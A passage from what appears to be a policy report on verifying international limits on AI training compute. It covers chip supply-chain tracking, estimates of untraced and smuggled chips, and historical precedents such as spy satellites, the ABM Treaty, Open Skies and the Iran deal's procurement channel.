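Inspectors could check each report against the one before it, and against supplies of parts. Suppose a chip needs six stacks of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. If memory makers delivered 6 million stacks, packagers should have finished about a million chips. If the packagers reported only 900,000, they would have to explain what happened to the other 600,000 stacks.

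This is feasible because so few companies are involved. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that TSMC dominates advanced packaging as well as chipmaking, and that SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron are the only producers of high-bandwidth memory. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also prefer tracking chips through this supply chain to searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are getting better at spreading a training run over many sites, which makes the size of any one site less informative.

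The same concentration creates a political problem, because much of the monitoring would take place in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory. Taipei would find it hard to accept Chinese inspectors at TSMC, so an international body might have to do the monitoring instead.

### Why hidden chips are the hardest part

Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, divide enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored sites within the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. They sorted the measures in eight treaty proposals by task. Six proposals include tracking chip production and seven include a registry of chip locations, but two have no measures for finding hidden capacity. Three would retain export controls on AI chips, so countries in a treaty could continue to deny chips to countries outside it.

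Four of the proposals set a firm ceiling on training, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. How much hidden capacity matters depends heavily on the ceiling chosen. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's description of three site sizes with the chip speed from the earlier training-run calculation.

| Hidden chips (H100-equivalents) | Outward signs | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
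|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Large water-cooling plant, unusual for the building's size | 290 days | 3 days |
| 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 8 years | 29 days |
| 100 | Fits in a 12-metre container | 79 years | 290 days |

With a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP, a dangerous site has to be fairly large, and satellites can usually find it if nobody is disguising it. At 10^24, a site the size of a single container can be dangerous. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detecting hidden capacity is the first method to fail as the ceiling falls. Tracking new chips is less affected because each chip is recorded individually, however small the site it goes to, and a secret factory for advanced chips would be far bigger than a container.

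The 10,000-chip boundary is rough. It rests on one analysis of public satellite images. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites, but a determined state may also be able to hide larger ones, and the paper does not rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Distributed training could also split one run across several sites below the boundary.

A more serious limitation, which the authors acknowledge, is that they assume each country's controls work and don't model how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. So their finding that the first two tasks are manageable may be too optimistic for rival states.

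If production tracking did work, the search for hidden chips would only have to succeed once, when the agreement began, because no new chips could be added to the hidden stock. That would be a large advantage, but it would make the starting count more important.

### How many chips are untraced?

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. These are really H100-equivalents, a measure of computing power: Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts a Google chip that is 2.3 times as fast as an H100 as 2.3. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to the company that owns them and identified sites holding 15% of the total, or about 3 million. The remainder without a named owner is:

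20.2 million − 15.7 million = 4.5 million

About 1.12 million of these belong to Chinese owners, whom Epoch AI treats as one group, and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown buyers. A 10^26 FLOP training run needs about 29,000 H100s for 100 days, so the untraced stock could complete:

4,500,000 ÷ 29,000 ≈ 155 runs at once

Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Those chips would be enough for about 35 runs. One run needs only about 0.14% of the world's stock, so even a very good count could miss enough chips for a violation.

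Public estimates are much less accurate than that. In April 2026, according to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI corrected a mistake in how it subtracted Oracle's chips. The mistake had inflated its world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, which is as large as the whole stock that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain unaccounted for.

Governments should be able to do much better than Epoch AI, because they can demand inventories from companies, while Epoch AI has to work from financial disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. Chip sellers also record revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler rather than the final owner. Epoch AI identified a low share of sites partly because it looked only for large, visible ones.

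### Smuggled chips

A smuggled chip usually appears in a seller's records, but under the name of a buyer who no longer has it. Comparing purchases with inventory can therefore reveal that chips are missing. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 make up one of the two largest cases in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the gap does not prove that the missing chips reached China.

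Epoch AI estimates that smugglers took 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is enough for about 23 simultaneous runs of 10^26 FLOP, or 10 to 55 across the confidence interval. It corresponds to about 466,000 physical chips, close to the estimate of more than 450,000 that Tavenner cited. The H100-equivalent figure is higher because many of the chips smuggled in 2025 were newer, faster models.

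The estimate combines two methods. One adds up alleged cases of diversion, which come to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The other multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by the volume each probably sells. The first method depends heavily on assuming that investigators have detected about a quarter of the diversion, a figure influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. It also depends on the Megaspeed allegations and a US indictment of employees of the server maker Supermicro, which together account for about nine-tenths of the alleged computing power.

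Other estimates are lower but compatible. CNAS (2025) gave a median of about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk reached 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 together. Their agreement adds less support than independent estimates would, because the ChinaTalk estimate and Epoch AI's model of dealers both built on the CNAS work.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, no longer disputes that smuggling happens, but his admission does not narrow the estimates of how much occurs. He used to say there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", Quartz reported. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He also expressed "great confidence" that Nvidia's own customers were not sending chips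 to China (CBS News, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*).

China may be better placed than the United States to count these chips. Epoch AI notes that selling them is legal inside China, and the Malaysian servers appeared in Chinese customs data. China could therefore declare many of them under a treaty. But Chinese companies would hesitate to disclose them unless the United States promised not to use the declarations for export enforcement. That promise would amount to an amnesty for some of the smuggling that American officials are now investigating.

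### Chips made in China

American records contain little information about Huawei's Ascend chips, because Chinese factories do not report their output to BIS. The tracking features that Congress wants in American exports would not cover Ascend chips either.

Huawei shipped 132,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, compared with Nvidia's 2.96 million, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Huawei's share was about 3% of the total for the companies in the comparison. At its rate that quarter, Huawei would add about 530,000 a year, enough for 18 simultaneous runs of 10^26 FLOP. Rated speed may overstate its chips' real performance, which also depends on memory and software.

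Within China, Huawei matters much more. In 2024 it reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910B chips, while Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China (Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that by April 2026 Huawei had become the country's leading source of new AI computing power, and attributes the change to the pause in Nvidia's H20 exports.

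Estimates of China's total computing power vary with what they include. Epoch AI's figure of just over 5% of the world's computing power leaves out smuggled chips and foreign chips that Chinese companies rent. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, including both. A second ChinaTalk estimate, based on the computing that Chinese AI services need, came to 2.8 million. It is a weak check on the first because its author already knew that result and admitted to a lot of guesswork.

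Declaring Ascend chips would carry a legal risk too. BIS warned in May 2025 that using certain Ascend chips could violate American export controls (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*).

### Does denial shrink what the records cover?

Export controls may be undermining their own usefulness for verification. When Washington blocks a sale, Chinese customers have more reason to buy from Huawei, whose chips don't appear in American sales records. Huawei's rise after the H20 pause fits this argument. Beijing's reluctance to import the H200 complicates it, because China now limits its purchases even when Washington is willing to sell.

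The usual reply is that the United States also restricts chipmaking equipment. BIS wrote in 2025 that its controls had "significantly reduced" China's ability to produce advanced chips itself. BIS was judging its own policy, but Huawei's small share of world output supports the claim, as does Epoch AI's finding that China's share of global computing power has fallen over time. Since December 2024 the controls have also covered high-bandwidth memory, and a shortage of it probably limits how many Ascend chips Huawei can finish.

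Both arguments can be right, because a ban on chip sales and a ban on equipment have different effects. Suppose China would add a million H100-equivalents of American chips in a year and 500,000 of its own. If a sales ban ended the American sales and raised Chinese production to 600,000, China would have far less computing power in total. But the amount outside American records would rise by 100,000, enough for three or four more runs of 10^26 FLOP. Equipment controls reduce that amount if they cut Chinese production by more than the loss of imports raises it. Nobody has measured the two effects separately.

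Denial has one clearer benefit for verification. Scher and Thiergart observe that export controls concentrate AI computing in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to take part.

To fill the gap, Chinese factories would have to report their production as TSMC would, and let inspectors check the figures. Beijing has a particular reason to resist, because accurate figures for output and defective chips would show Washington how well its equipment controls were working and which part of the Chinese supply chain to restrict next.

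## How spy satellites became accepted treaty verification

In the 1950s, Soviet leaders had much the same reason to hide their bombers and missiles as Beijing now has to hide its chip output. Accurate figures would have shown a rival where they were weak. They called American attempts to photograph their bases espionage, but in 1972 they signed a treaty that protected American spy satellites from interference. Declassified documents show how this happened, but the reasons are still open to some debate.

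### Eisenhower's Open Skies offer

On 21 July 1955, at a summit in Geneva, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange military information and let each other's aircraft photograph their territory. He hoped the flights would reassure both sides that no surprise attack was coming. The proposal became known as Open Skies.

Nikita Khrushchev, the Communist Party leader, rejected the plan at the buffet that evening. The American ambassador to Moscow, Bohlen (1955), described the Soviet reaction as "100 percent negative" in his *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva*. Khrushchev argued that the flights would only help each side's intelligence service confirm the fragments of information it already had. He also complained that the plan would not cut armaments, which he saw as the right way to reduce tension.

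The terms were reciprocal, but the United States stood to gain more, because Soviet officials could already learn a lot about American bases from maps and newspapers, while the Soviet Union was largely closed to foreigners. *From U-2 to CORONA* (Sislin and Caddell, 2017), by two teachers at the US National Intelligence University, interprets the refusal partly as an understandable effort to hide Soviet weaknesses. Khrushchev would have been even more suspicious if he had known about the U-2, a spy plane designed to fly too high for Soviet defences. Eisenhower had authorised the production of thirty U-2s in November 1954 (Eisenhower Library, *U-2 Spy Plane Incident*), eight months before he offered to make such flights legal.

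### The U-2 and Corona

After the Soviet refusal, Eisenhower sent the U-2s without permission. Soviet radars tracked them from the start, and Moscow protested, but its fighters and missiles could not reach them. On 1 May 1960 a missile brought one down, and Soviet forces captured the pilot, Francis Gary Powers, two weeks before a summit in Paris.

Khrushchev told the French president, Charles de Gaulle, why he objected to American overflights, according to the Wilson Center's *Transcript of the Conversation between N.S. Khrushchev and the President* (1960). He accepted that every country gathers intelligence, but said there were legal ways of doing it, such as an ambassador reporting what he learned. He also complained that the United States claimed a right to fly over the Soviet Union but had threatened nuclear war if Soviet aircraft appeared over America. The summit collapsed after he said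 he would attend only if Washington condemned the flights, punished those responsible and withdrew its threat to continue them.

In the same quarrel, de Gaulle remarked that a newly launched Soviet satellite had crossed France 18 times without his permission, according to an account published by the CIA. In the version Sislin and Caddell quote, Khrushchev replied that he cared about an object flying over the Soviet Union only if it flew "with a man in it". Eisenhower wrote "most interesting" in his notes.

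The Soviet Union would have struggled to argue that satellites needed permission to pass over other countries, because its own Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, had done so without permission in October 1957. Four days after the launch, a senior Pentagon official happily told Eisenhower that Sputnik had established the international character of orbital space.

In August 1960, Corona, the first successful American photographic satellite, dropped its film in a capsule that an Air Force plane caught in mid-air. That one-day mission produced more imagery of the Soviet Union than four years of U-2 flights, according to *Secrecy and U.S. Satellite Reconnaissance, 1958-1976* (Richelson, 2007). The US government publicly described Corona as part of a scientific programme called Discoverer. Corona could show buildings, submarines and aircraft but little detail, so from 1963 a second satellite,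 Gambit, took close-up pictures of the places Corona had found.

### The Soviet attempt to outlaw satellite spying

In 1962 the Soviet Union proposed a declaration of principles for outer space that called the use of satellites to collect intelligence over foreign territory "incompatible with the objectives of mankind" (United Nations, *International Co-operation in the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space*, 1962). A companion draft on rescuing astronauts would have required countries to return lost spacecraft, except those carrying intelligence-gathering devices. Because Corona satellites returned their film to Earth in capsules, the exception would have let Soviet authorities keep any capsule that landed on their territory.

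Washington responded by trying to make satellite photography seem ordinary. The CIA's *Draft Report on Satellite Reconnaissance Programs*, written that year, advised officials to say "observation of the earth" instead of "reconnaissance", compare space to the high seas, and brief allies privately without leaving documents behind. The report estimated that the Soviet Union might be able to attack satellites by 1963. It said the United States probably could not prevent an attempt, but could make one more politically damaging by spreading the idea that attacking any spacecraft in peacetime was illegal. The report opposed letting anyone inspect American satellites before launch, or requiring the government to declare each satellite's purpose, except under specific disarmament agreements.

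By July 1963, two State Department officials, Cleveland and Meeker, thought that talks on a nuclear test ban and Moscow's quarrel with China had improved the chances of agreement on space law (*Memorandum From the Assistant Secretary of State for International Organization Affairs*). In September the Soviet ambassador to the United Nations was still asking for a ban on satellite spying, but on 13 December the General Assembly unanimously adopted a declaration of legal principles that left the ban out.

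In January 1964, the CIA memorandum *Possible Disclosure of Satellite Reconnaissance* (1964) judged that the Soviet Union had "relaxed (but not abandoned)" its demand for a ban on spy satellites. Moscow had stopped insisting on a ban as a condition of any agreement on space, and the Soviet press had mostly stopped complaining, but Moscow had not conceded that the satellites were legal. Thomas Hughes, who ran the State Department's intelligence bureau, suggested that it might be saving that concession for later bargaining.

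### Article XII, clause by clause

By the late 1960s American analysts trusted their satellite photographs enough to conclude that sites missing from them did not exist. One 1968 report stated that the Soviet Union had established no new complexes for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in the past year. According to The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites*, the analysts reasoned that Corona satellites would have photographed any new complexes. Verifying a limit requires this kind of confidence, because a Verifier has to show that the Prover has nothing beyond what it declared.

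The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of May 1972 restricted defences against missiles. Its supporters reasoned that if neither country could protect itself, neither would gain from striking first, and both would have less reason to build more missiles. The treaty allowed each country two defended areas, which a 1974 protocol reduced to one. The three paragraphs of Article XII covered verification.

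Each party "shall use national technical means of verification at its disposal", in keeping with generally recognised principles of international law. National technical means are a state's own satellites and other remote sensors, used to check a treaty without entering the other side's territory. The euphemism let both governments rely on spy satellites without admitting they had any.

The reference to international law ruled out flights like the U-2's, but it did not settle whether satellites were lawful. American negotiators considered adding a statement that existing practices could continue. The Soviet delegation at first agreed not to respond to such a statement, but in February 1972 it said it would reply that Article XII was adequate as it stood. American agencies disagreed about what to do. An officer following the talks for the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which ran the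 satellites, noted a worry that without the statement Moscow might later challenge the satellites or American listening stations in third countries.

Each party promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means, as long as those means operated lawfully under the first paragraph. Destroying or blinding a satellite would clearly break the promise. It was less clear whether the promise covered developing a weapon that could do this, such as the one the Soviet Union had tested in October 1970.

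Neither party could use deliberate concealment that impeded verification by national technical means. The ban exempted current practices in construction, assembly, conversion and overhaul. A shipyard that had always built submarines under a roof could keep doing so, but a party could not start covering missile silos to hide them.

The ban on concealment did little about weapons disguised as other systems. In August 1972 Lew Allen, a general at the NRO, warned that the Soviet Union might develop a missile defence disguised as an anti-aircraft system. American intelligence learned a lot about Soviet missiles from telemetry, the signals they sent to the ground during tests. The Soviet Union could withhold these signals without giving the United States grounds for protest, because operational anti-aircraft tests often included no telemetry.

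The Interim Agreement, a companion deal that froze the number of missile launchers, used the same verification clauses (text reproduced in Aerospace Corporation, 2021).

### The choice to reuse spy satellites

American officials considered building a separate verification satellite. In May 1969 NASA's administrator, Thomas Paine, proposed an open system used only to check compliance. It would have kept the secret satellites out of the negotiations and given Washington evidence it could show in public if a secret satellite found a violation. A few years earlier, Adrian Fisher of the US arms control agency had proposed an international body to store photographs supplied by both countries. The government adopted neither idea.

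Keeping the spy satellites was cheaper and quicker because they already worked, but their secrecy made it hard to persuade Congress and the public that anyone could check the treaties. According to Richelson (2007), in *Declassifying the “Fact of” Satellite Reconnaissance*, President Jimmy Carter acknowledged the satellites in October 1978 because he needed to make that case.

The satellites also complicated a proposed ban on testing missiles that release several warheads. An observer would detect such a test by seeing multiple objects separate in space, but American spy satellites also released multiple objects. Allen reported in 1969 that the NRO could not find a definition that covered the warheads but not the satellites' film capsules. Corona and Gambit each carried two capsules by then, and Hexagon, the planned replacement for Corona, would carry four.

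### The Standing Consultative Commission

The treaty created a Standing Consultative Commission, which the State Department says was meant to help carry out the treaty and consider questions that arose. Delegations from the two governments met privately in Geneva, normally at least twice a year. The commission had no neutral chairman and could not impose penalties. Either side could ask about something its satellites had detected, and the other could volunteer an explanation.

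This worked well for ambiguous sightings. In 1973 the United States asked about a new kind of silo that might have held extra missiles. The Soviet delegation said the silos were for launch control, and American intelligence later agreed. The Soviet Union also complained about shelters that American crews had put over missile silos during construction, and the United States eventually made the shelters smaller.

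The commission was much less effective when one side had knowingly broken the rules. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's edge, facing outward, and this one was far inland. Moscow did not dispute the radar's location or size, but insisted that it was for tracking objects in space. It admitted the violation only in 1989, under Mikhail Gorbachev, and then agreed to dismantle the radar.

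### Why did Moscow change its position?

Sislin and Caddell argue that both governments expected to gain more than they would lose from free access to space, and that these two governments set the norms. Their summary is persuasive, but several more specific explanations fit the years around 1963 and the 1972 treaty differently.

The Soviet Union acquired photographic satellites of its own. In July 1962 Khrushchev told the American ambassador that he had seen pictures they had taken of airfields and factories. Soviet policy did not change at once, and Soviet diplomats were still seeking a ban on satellite spying more than a year later. The satellites mattered more to Soviet policy as the armed forces came to depend on them. By the end of 1970, American notes on the treaty talks recorded a Soviet "desire to protect their own satellite capability".

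Moscow also had no practical way to stop the American satellites in the early 1960s. According to the January 1964 memorandum, this was part of the reason Moscow was prepared to tolerate them. It explains that reluctant tolerance, but not why the Soviet Union later promised not to interfere with the satellites, since by then it had begun testing anti-satellite weapons.

Khrushchev's remark about "a man in it" suggests it mattered that satellites carried no one. A captured pilot was proof of a violation and a public humiliation, while a satellite passed overhead unseen by almost everyone. However, the 1962 draft condemned satellites even though they had nobody on board. Moscow also did not object to every foreign observer on the ground, and in 1955 it had proposed its own plan for inspectors at places such as main roads and airfields. Satellites were easier for Moscow to accept because they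 were less intrusive, but this was not enough to make it accept them.

The wish for a treaty best explains why the two governments went from tolerating spy satellites to protecting them in law. Moscow wanted to restrain American missile defences, and Washington would not sign without a way to check Soviet defences. Richard Helms, the CIA director, said in 1972 that confidence in intelligence estimates had allowed President Nixon to enter the talks. The treaty also resolved the complaint Khrushchev had made at the buffet in 1955, because it paired surveillance with limits on weapons.

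By 1972, the Soviet Union also had less weakness to hide. It had about 1,600 ICBM launchers to the United States' 1,054, and photographs of the Soviet launchers may even have helped deter an attack. China has a much smaller stock of AI chips than the United States, so its position is closer to that of the Soviet Union in 1955, when the Soviets had more weakness to hide.

### Open Skies in 1992

Eisenhower's idea returned after the Cold War in a form that Moscow accepted. The Open Skies Treaty, signed in 1992 by NATO countries and former members of the Soviet bloc, let its members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory. The flights were as intrusive as the U-2's, but the host had a say in almost every step:

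1. The parties certified each type of aircraft and its sensors in advance. Optical cameras could show details no smaller than 30 centimetres, enough to tell a tank from a truck, and every member had to be able to buy equivalent equipment.
2. The visiting team gave at least 72 hours' notice of its arrival.
3. The host inspected the aircraft and its sensors for anything the treaty did not allow. It could also insist that the visitors use one of its own certified aircraft.
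4. The visitors proposed a route. The host could not refuse to let them see a place because it was secret, although it could object on grounds of flight safety.
5. Officials from the host country flew on the aircraft.
6. Both countries received the images, and any other member could buy a copy.

The United States already had sharper pictures from its satellites, so the treaty was more valuable to members without satellites. The treaty's images were also not secret, so a government could show them to others as evidence. Limiting the cameras' resolution eased the trade-off between transparency and security, because a host country knew in advance the finest detail a visitor could record.

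Certification did not permanently remove suspicion. Some American officials later argued that Russia was using its flights to map infrastructure it might attack in a war. The United States also accused Russia of restricting flights over Kaliningrad and near its border with Georgia. These disputes were about what each side did with its access, so inspecting cameras could not resolve them.

### Inspectors at the missile factories

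Moscow accepted on-site inspection later than it accepted satellites. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. Inspectors from each country counted the other's missiles, watched their destruction and made short-notice visits to former missile sites. Each side could also station inspectors outside one of the other's factories for up to 13 years, the Americans at Votkinsk in Russia and the Soviets at Magna in Utah.

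The factory at Votkinsk still made a permitted missile, the SS-25, whose first stage resembled that of the banned SS-20. American inspectors installed an X-ray machine to tell the two missiles apart without opening the container. This is a useful precedent for monitoring chips as they leave a factory, because the inspectors stayed at the exit and measured only what they needed to distinguish a legal product from an illegal one.

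During the negotiations, Washington had called for inspections almost anywhere at short notice, partly because it expected Moscow to refuse. When Gorbachev's government showed that it would accept them, American agencies and companies began to worry about Soviet inspectors in their own secret facilities, and the United States asked for less. American officials who want wide access to Chinese data centres might also ask for less if China sought the same access in return.

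### What remains in 2026

The United States left the ABM Treaty on 13 June 2002, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*, because the Bush administration wanted to build missile defences. It left the INF Treaty in August 2019, accusing Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile. INF inspections had ended on schedule in 2001, before the disputed missile appeared. The United States withdrew from the Open Skies Treaty in November 2020 and Russia in December 2021, but the other members stayed. New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, contained the same promise not to interfere with satellites. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

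The satellites still operate because photographing a rival from orbit never required its permission. The end of a treaty removed only their legal protection. The Open Skies flights and the factory inspections depended on consent and stopped when that consent ended.

### Where the comparison with chips fails

Spy satellites are the best historical precedent for adapting a tool despite its hostile origin, but they were built to collect intelligence rather than to deny the Soviet Union anything. A Corona satellite could not disable a missile, and no software update could make it do so, whereas a location check runs on the chip itself, where new firmware could add restrictions. Satellites could still cause harm, because American planners could use the photographs that verified silos to target those silos. Moscow could accept this partly because its own satellites gave Soviet planners the same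 information about American silos.

Each side also built and operated its own satellites, so Soviet officials could watch the United States without having to trust American cameras. Nothing comparable exists for chips, because China cannot observe American data centres as well as the United States can observe Nvidia's foreign customers.

Another difference is that the Soviet Union could not stop the satellites, whereas China can keep American tracking out of its data centres by not importing American chips, as it has already partly done. Soviet leaders had years to get used to the surveillance before they negotiated about it, and by then refusing it would have lost them a treaty without hiding much. China can refuse chip tracking before getting used to it.

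The greatest difference between missile silos and data centres is how much an outsider can see. Silos were large and fixed and took months to build, and counting them came close to counting the missiles they could launch. A photograph of a data centre's roof cannot show what the chips inside are computing. The purpose of the Krasnoyarsk radar was disputed for six years even though everyone could see the radar, and a training run can finish in a hundred days, long before a dispute of that length would be settled.

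Article XII's rules could be more useful for chips than the sensors it protected. The parties to a compute limit could promise not to jam timed messages, tamper with landmark servers, or disguise the cooling and power equipment that makes a large data centre visible. They would need an exemption for ordinary practice, like the one for Soviet and American shipyards, because companies put data centres in plain warehouses and route their traffic indirectly for commercial reasons. They would also have to record what counted as ordinary when the agreement began, or any party could claim that a new form of concealment was existing practice.

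## How the Iran nuclear deal absorbed sanctions monitoring

The sanctions on Iran's nuclear programme are a closer precedent for chip controls than spy satellites are because the sanctions, like chip controls, were meant to deny a country technology. From 2006 the UN Security Council barred countries from selling Iran equipment for enriching uranium, and governments monitored Iranian purchases to enforce the ban. In July 2015 Iran reached an agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. The JCPOA kept part of the monitoring system and gave Iran a seat on the body that ran it.

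### How governments watched Iran's purchases

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3% to 5%, and a weapon needs about 90%. Iran raises the percentage with centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at very high speed. For years Iran had trouble making some of the centrifuge parts, so it bought them abroad, often through front companies.

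Resolution 1737 (December 2006) banned most of this trade. Some sales, such as equipment for ordinary power reactors, remained legal, but the exporting country had to obtain the right to verify where and how Iran used the goods. Resolution 1929 (June 2010) called on governments to inspect suspicious cargo and required them to seize banned goods. It also created a panel of experts to monitor how countries applied the sanctions. Twelve Council members voted for it, Brazil and Turkey voted against, and Lebanon abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Additional Sanctions on Iran* (2010).

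An interdiction often began when a national intelligence agency learned of an Iranian order. Its government would alert a country on the shipping route, and customs officers there would seize the goods. If that country reported the seizure to the Council, the panel could examine the goods and try to trace the seller. The panel had only eight members and no inspectors in Iran, so it depended on what governments chose to report.

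The UN Security Council's *Final report of the Panel of Experts established pursuant to resolution 1929* (2015) describes a year during the negotiations in which the panel found no new banned nuclear purchases and no government reported any. *U.N. Panel Reports “Drastic” Reduction in Reporting on Illicit Iranian Procurement* (Chin and Lincy, 2015) quotes the panel's two possible explanations, that Iran was buying less or that governments were withholding reports to protect the talks. A Verifier would need to know which explanation was true.

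The panel also noted that Iran still denied the legitimacy of parts of the resolutions. Iran therefore objected to the sanctions on principle, much as China objects to American chip controls, but it later accepted a revised version of the purchase checks.

### The procurement channel

The revised version was a procurement channel, the only legal route for selling Iran certain nuclear-related goods. The rules are in EEAS's *Annex IV*, an annex to the deal published by the European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service. The final step comes from the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* (2015), which endorsed the deal:

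1. The exporting country's government applies to the Security Council. It describes the goods, names the seller and buyer, and says where and how Iran will use them. An Iranian authority signs a certificate confirming the use.
2. An EU coordinator, who has no vote, forwards the application to the Procurement Working Group. Its members are China, France, Germany, Iran, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States.
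3. Each member has 20 working days to approve or reject the sale, and any member can ask for 10 more.
4. The group recommends approval once every member has agreed, or if no member has objected after 30 working days.
5. If a member objects, any two members have five working days to refer the application to the Joint Commission, which represents all the parties to the deal. The Commission then has 10 working days to approve the sale by consensus. Otherwise the recommendation is to refuse.
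6. The recommendation goes to the Security Council and takes effect unless the Council adopts a resolution rejecting it within five working days.

Any one of the seven governments in the working group could block a sale, but it had to object in time, because the group treated silence as consent. In the Security Council, a permanent member that supported an approved sale could veto a resolution to reject it, so an American official who disliked a sale had to stop it in the working group.

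The channel covered goods on two lists that the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, had drawn up for its own export controls. One list covers goods made specifically for nuclear work, and the other covers dual-use goods, which also have ordinary industrial uses. Exporters also had to apply to sell anything else they thought could help Iran break the deal.

The channel made illegal purchases easier to identify. Under the sanctions, investigators often had to show that a pump or a metal tube was meant for a banned activity. Once the channel opened, importing controlled goods without approval was itself a violation, whatever Iran planned to do with them. A chip agreement could similarly treat any chip missing from the shared registry as a violation, without requiring proof of what it had computed.

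### Who checked the imports

Annex IV split end-use checks between the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the exporting countries. Iran had to give the IAEA access to the places where it intended to use imports from the nuclear list. For dual-use goods, Iran had to let the exporting country check how they were used. The Joint Commission could send experts to help, which would have been useful to a small exporting country without its own specialists.

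The division was sensible, though the EEAS text does not explain it. IAEA inspectors already worked at Iran's nuclear sites, whereas a dual-use machine might go to a car factory that they had no other reason to enter. The exporter's right to check carried over from the sanctions almost unchanged. For certain transfers, Resolution 2231 repeated the old requirement that exporters have "a right to verify the end-use and end-use location" of the goods.

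The Iran deal gave exporters a right to check how Iran used their goods, but an exporter that wanted more Iranian business had little reason to look hard for violations. The procurement channel's half-yearly reports give totals for applications but not for end-use checks, so they do not show whether exporters made any. Under Annex IV, a government that suspected a forbidden purchase could take it to a commission that included Iran. American end-use visits in China rest on a similar right, but a bad result there goes to the agency that decides on penalties.

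The applications themselves were sensitive, because they showed seven governments what Iran was buying and where it would use it. EEAS's *Statement on Confidentiality in the Procurement Working Group and the Joint Commission* required every participant to prevent unauthorised disclosure, with physical security if necessary. That could limit leaks to the public, but Iran still had to show its purchases to the American government.

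### How many countries applied

Few countries used the channel. The totals below come from the UN Security Council's *Eighth six-month report of the Facilitator* (2019) and *Fourteenth six-month report of the Facilitator* (2022), and from a later report to the Council (2025). The Facilitator was the Council member responsible for tracking the resolution's implementation.

| Total by | Applications | Approved | Not approved | Withdrawn |
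|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | 44 | 30 | 5 | 9 |
| December 2022 | 52 | 37 | 5 | 10 |
| June 2025 | 52 | 37 | 5 | 10 |

All 52 applications came from five countries. Reviewers took an average of 50 calendar days per application, which was most of the time available. They normally had 40 working days, or about 56 calendar days.

The American withdrawal in May 2018 seems to have reduced demand. A report to the UN Security Council (2018) counted 13 applications from three countries in the half-year that included the withdrawal. In the next half-year, according to the UN Security Council, the working group reviewed only five new ones, all from one country. Applicants may have had other reasons to hesitate, but American sanctions made trade with Iran risky even for companies with Council approval.

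The UN Security Council's *Report of the Joint Commission to the Security Council* (2025) says that the channel's working group met five times in the six months to May 2025, although it had no applications to review. By then it had held 99 meetings in total, almost two for every application it had ever received.

These numbers do not measure how much Iran bought outside the channel. In January 2017 a UN official told the Council that the Secretary-General had received no report of forbidden nuclear sales to Iran and had seen none in public sources (UN Security Council's *Non-proliferation* (2017)). That was encouraging, but governments may have known more than they reported, as they may have in the panel's quiet final year.

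The case-by-case method would also be hard to apply to chips, because the channel handled fewer than six applications a year. A joint body could perhaps review every order for a very large data centre, but it would have to rely on registry entries and random checks for smaller shipments.

### What was new

The deal reused exporters' control lists, their right to check end use, and the UN Security Council's oversight of sales. Countries continued to gather their own intelligence outside the deal. But most of the evidence about Iran's compliance came from monitoring unrelated to sanctions.

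IAEA inspectors used cameras and seals to track centrifuge rotors from the workshops where Iran made them. This monitoring was meant to last 20 years, and similar monitoring of uranium ore concentrate was meant to last 25. Instruments at the enrichment plants continuously measured the enrichment of uranium gas, so inspectors did not have to rely only on occasional samples. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and to keep no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium gas (about 203 kg of uranium).

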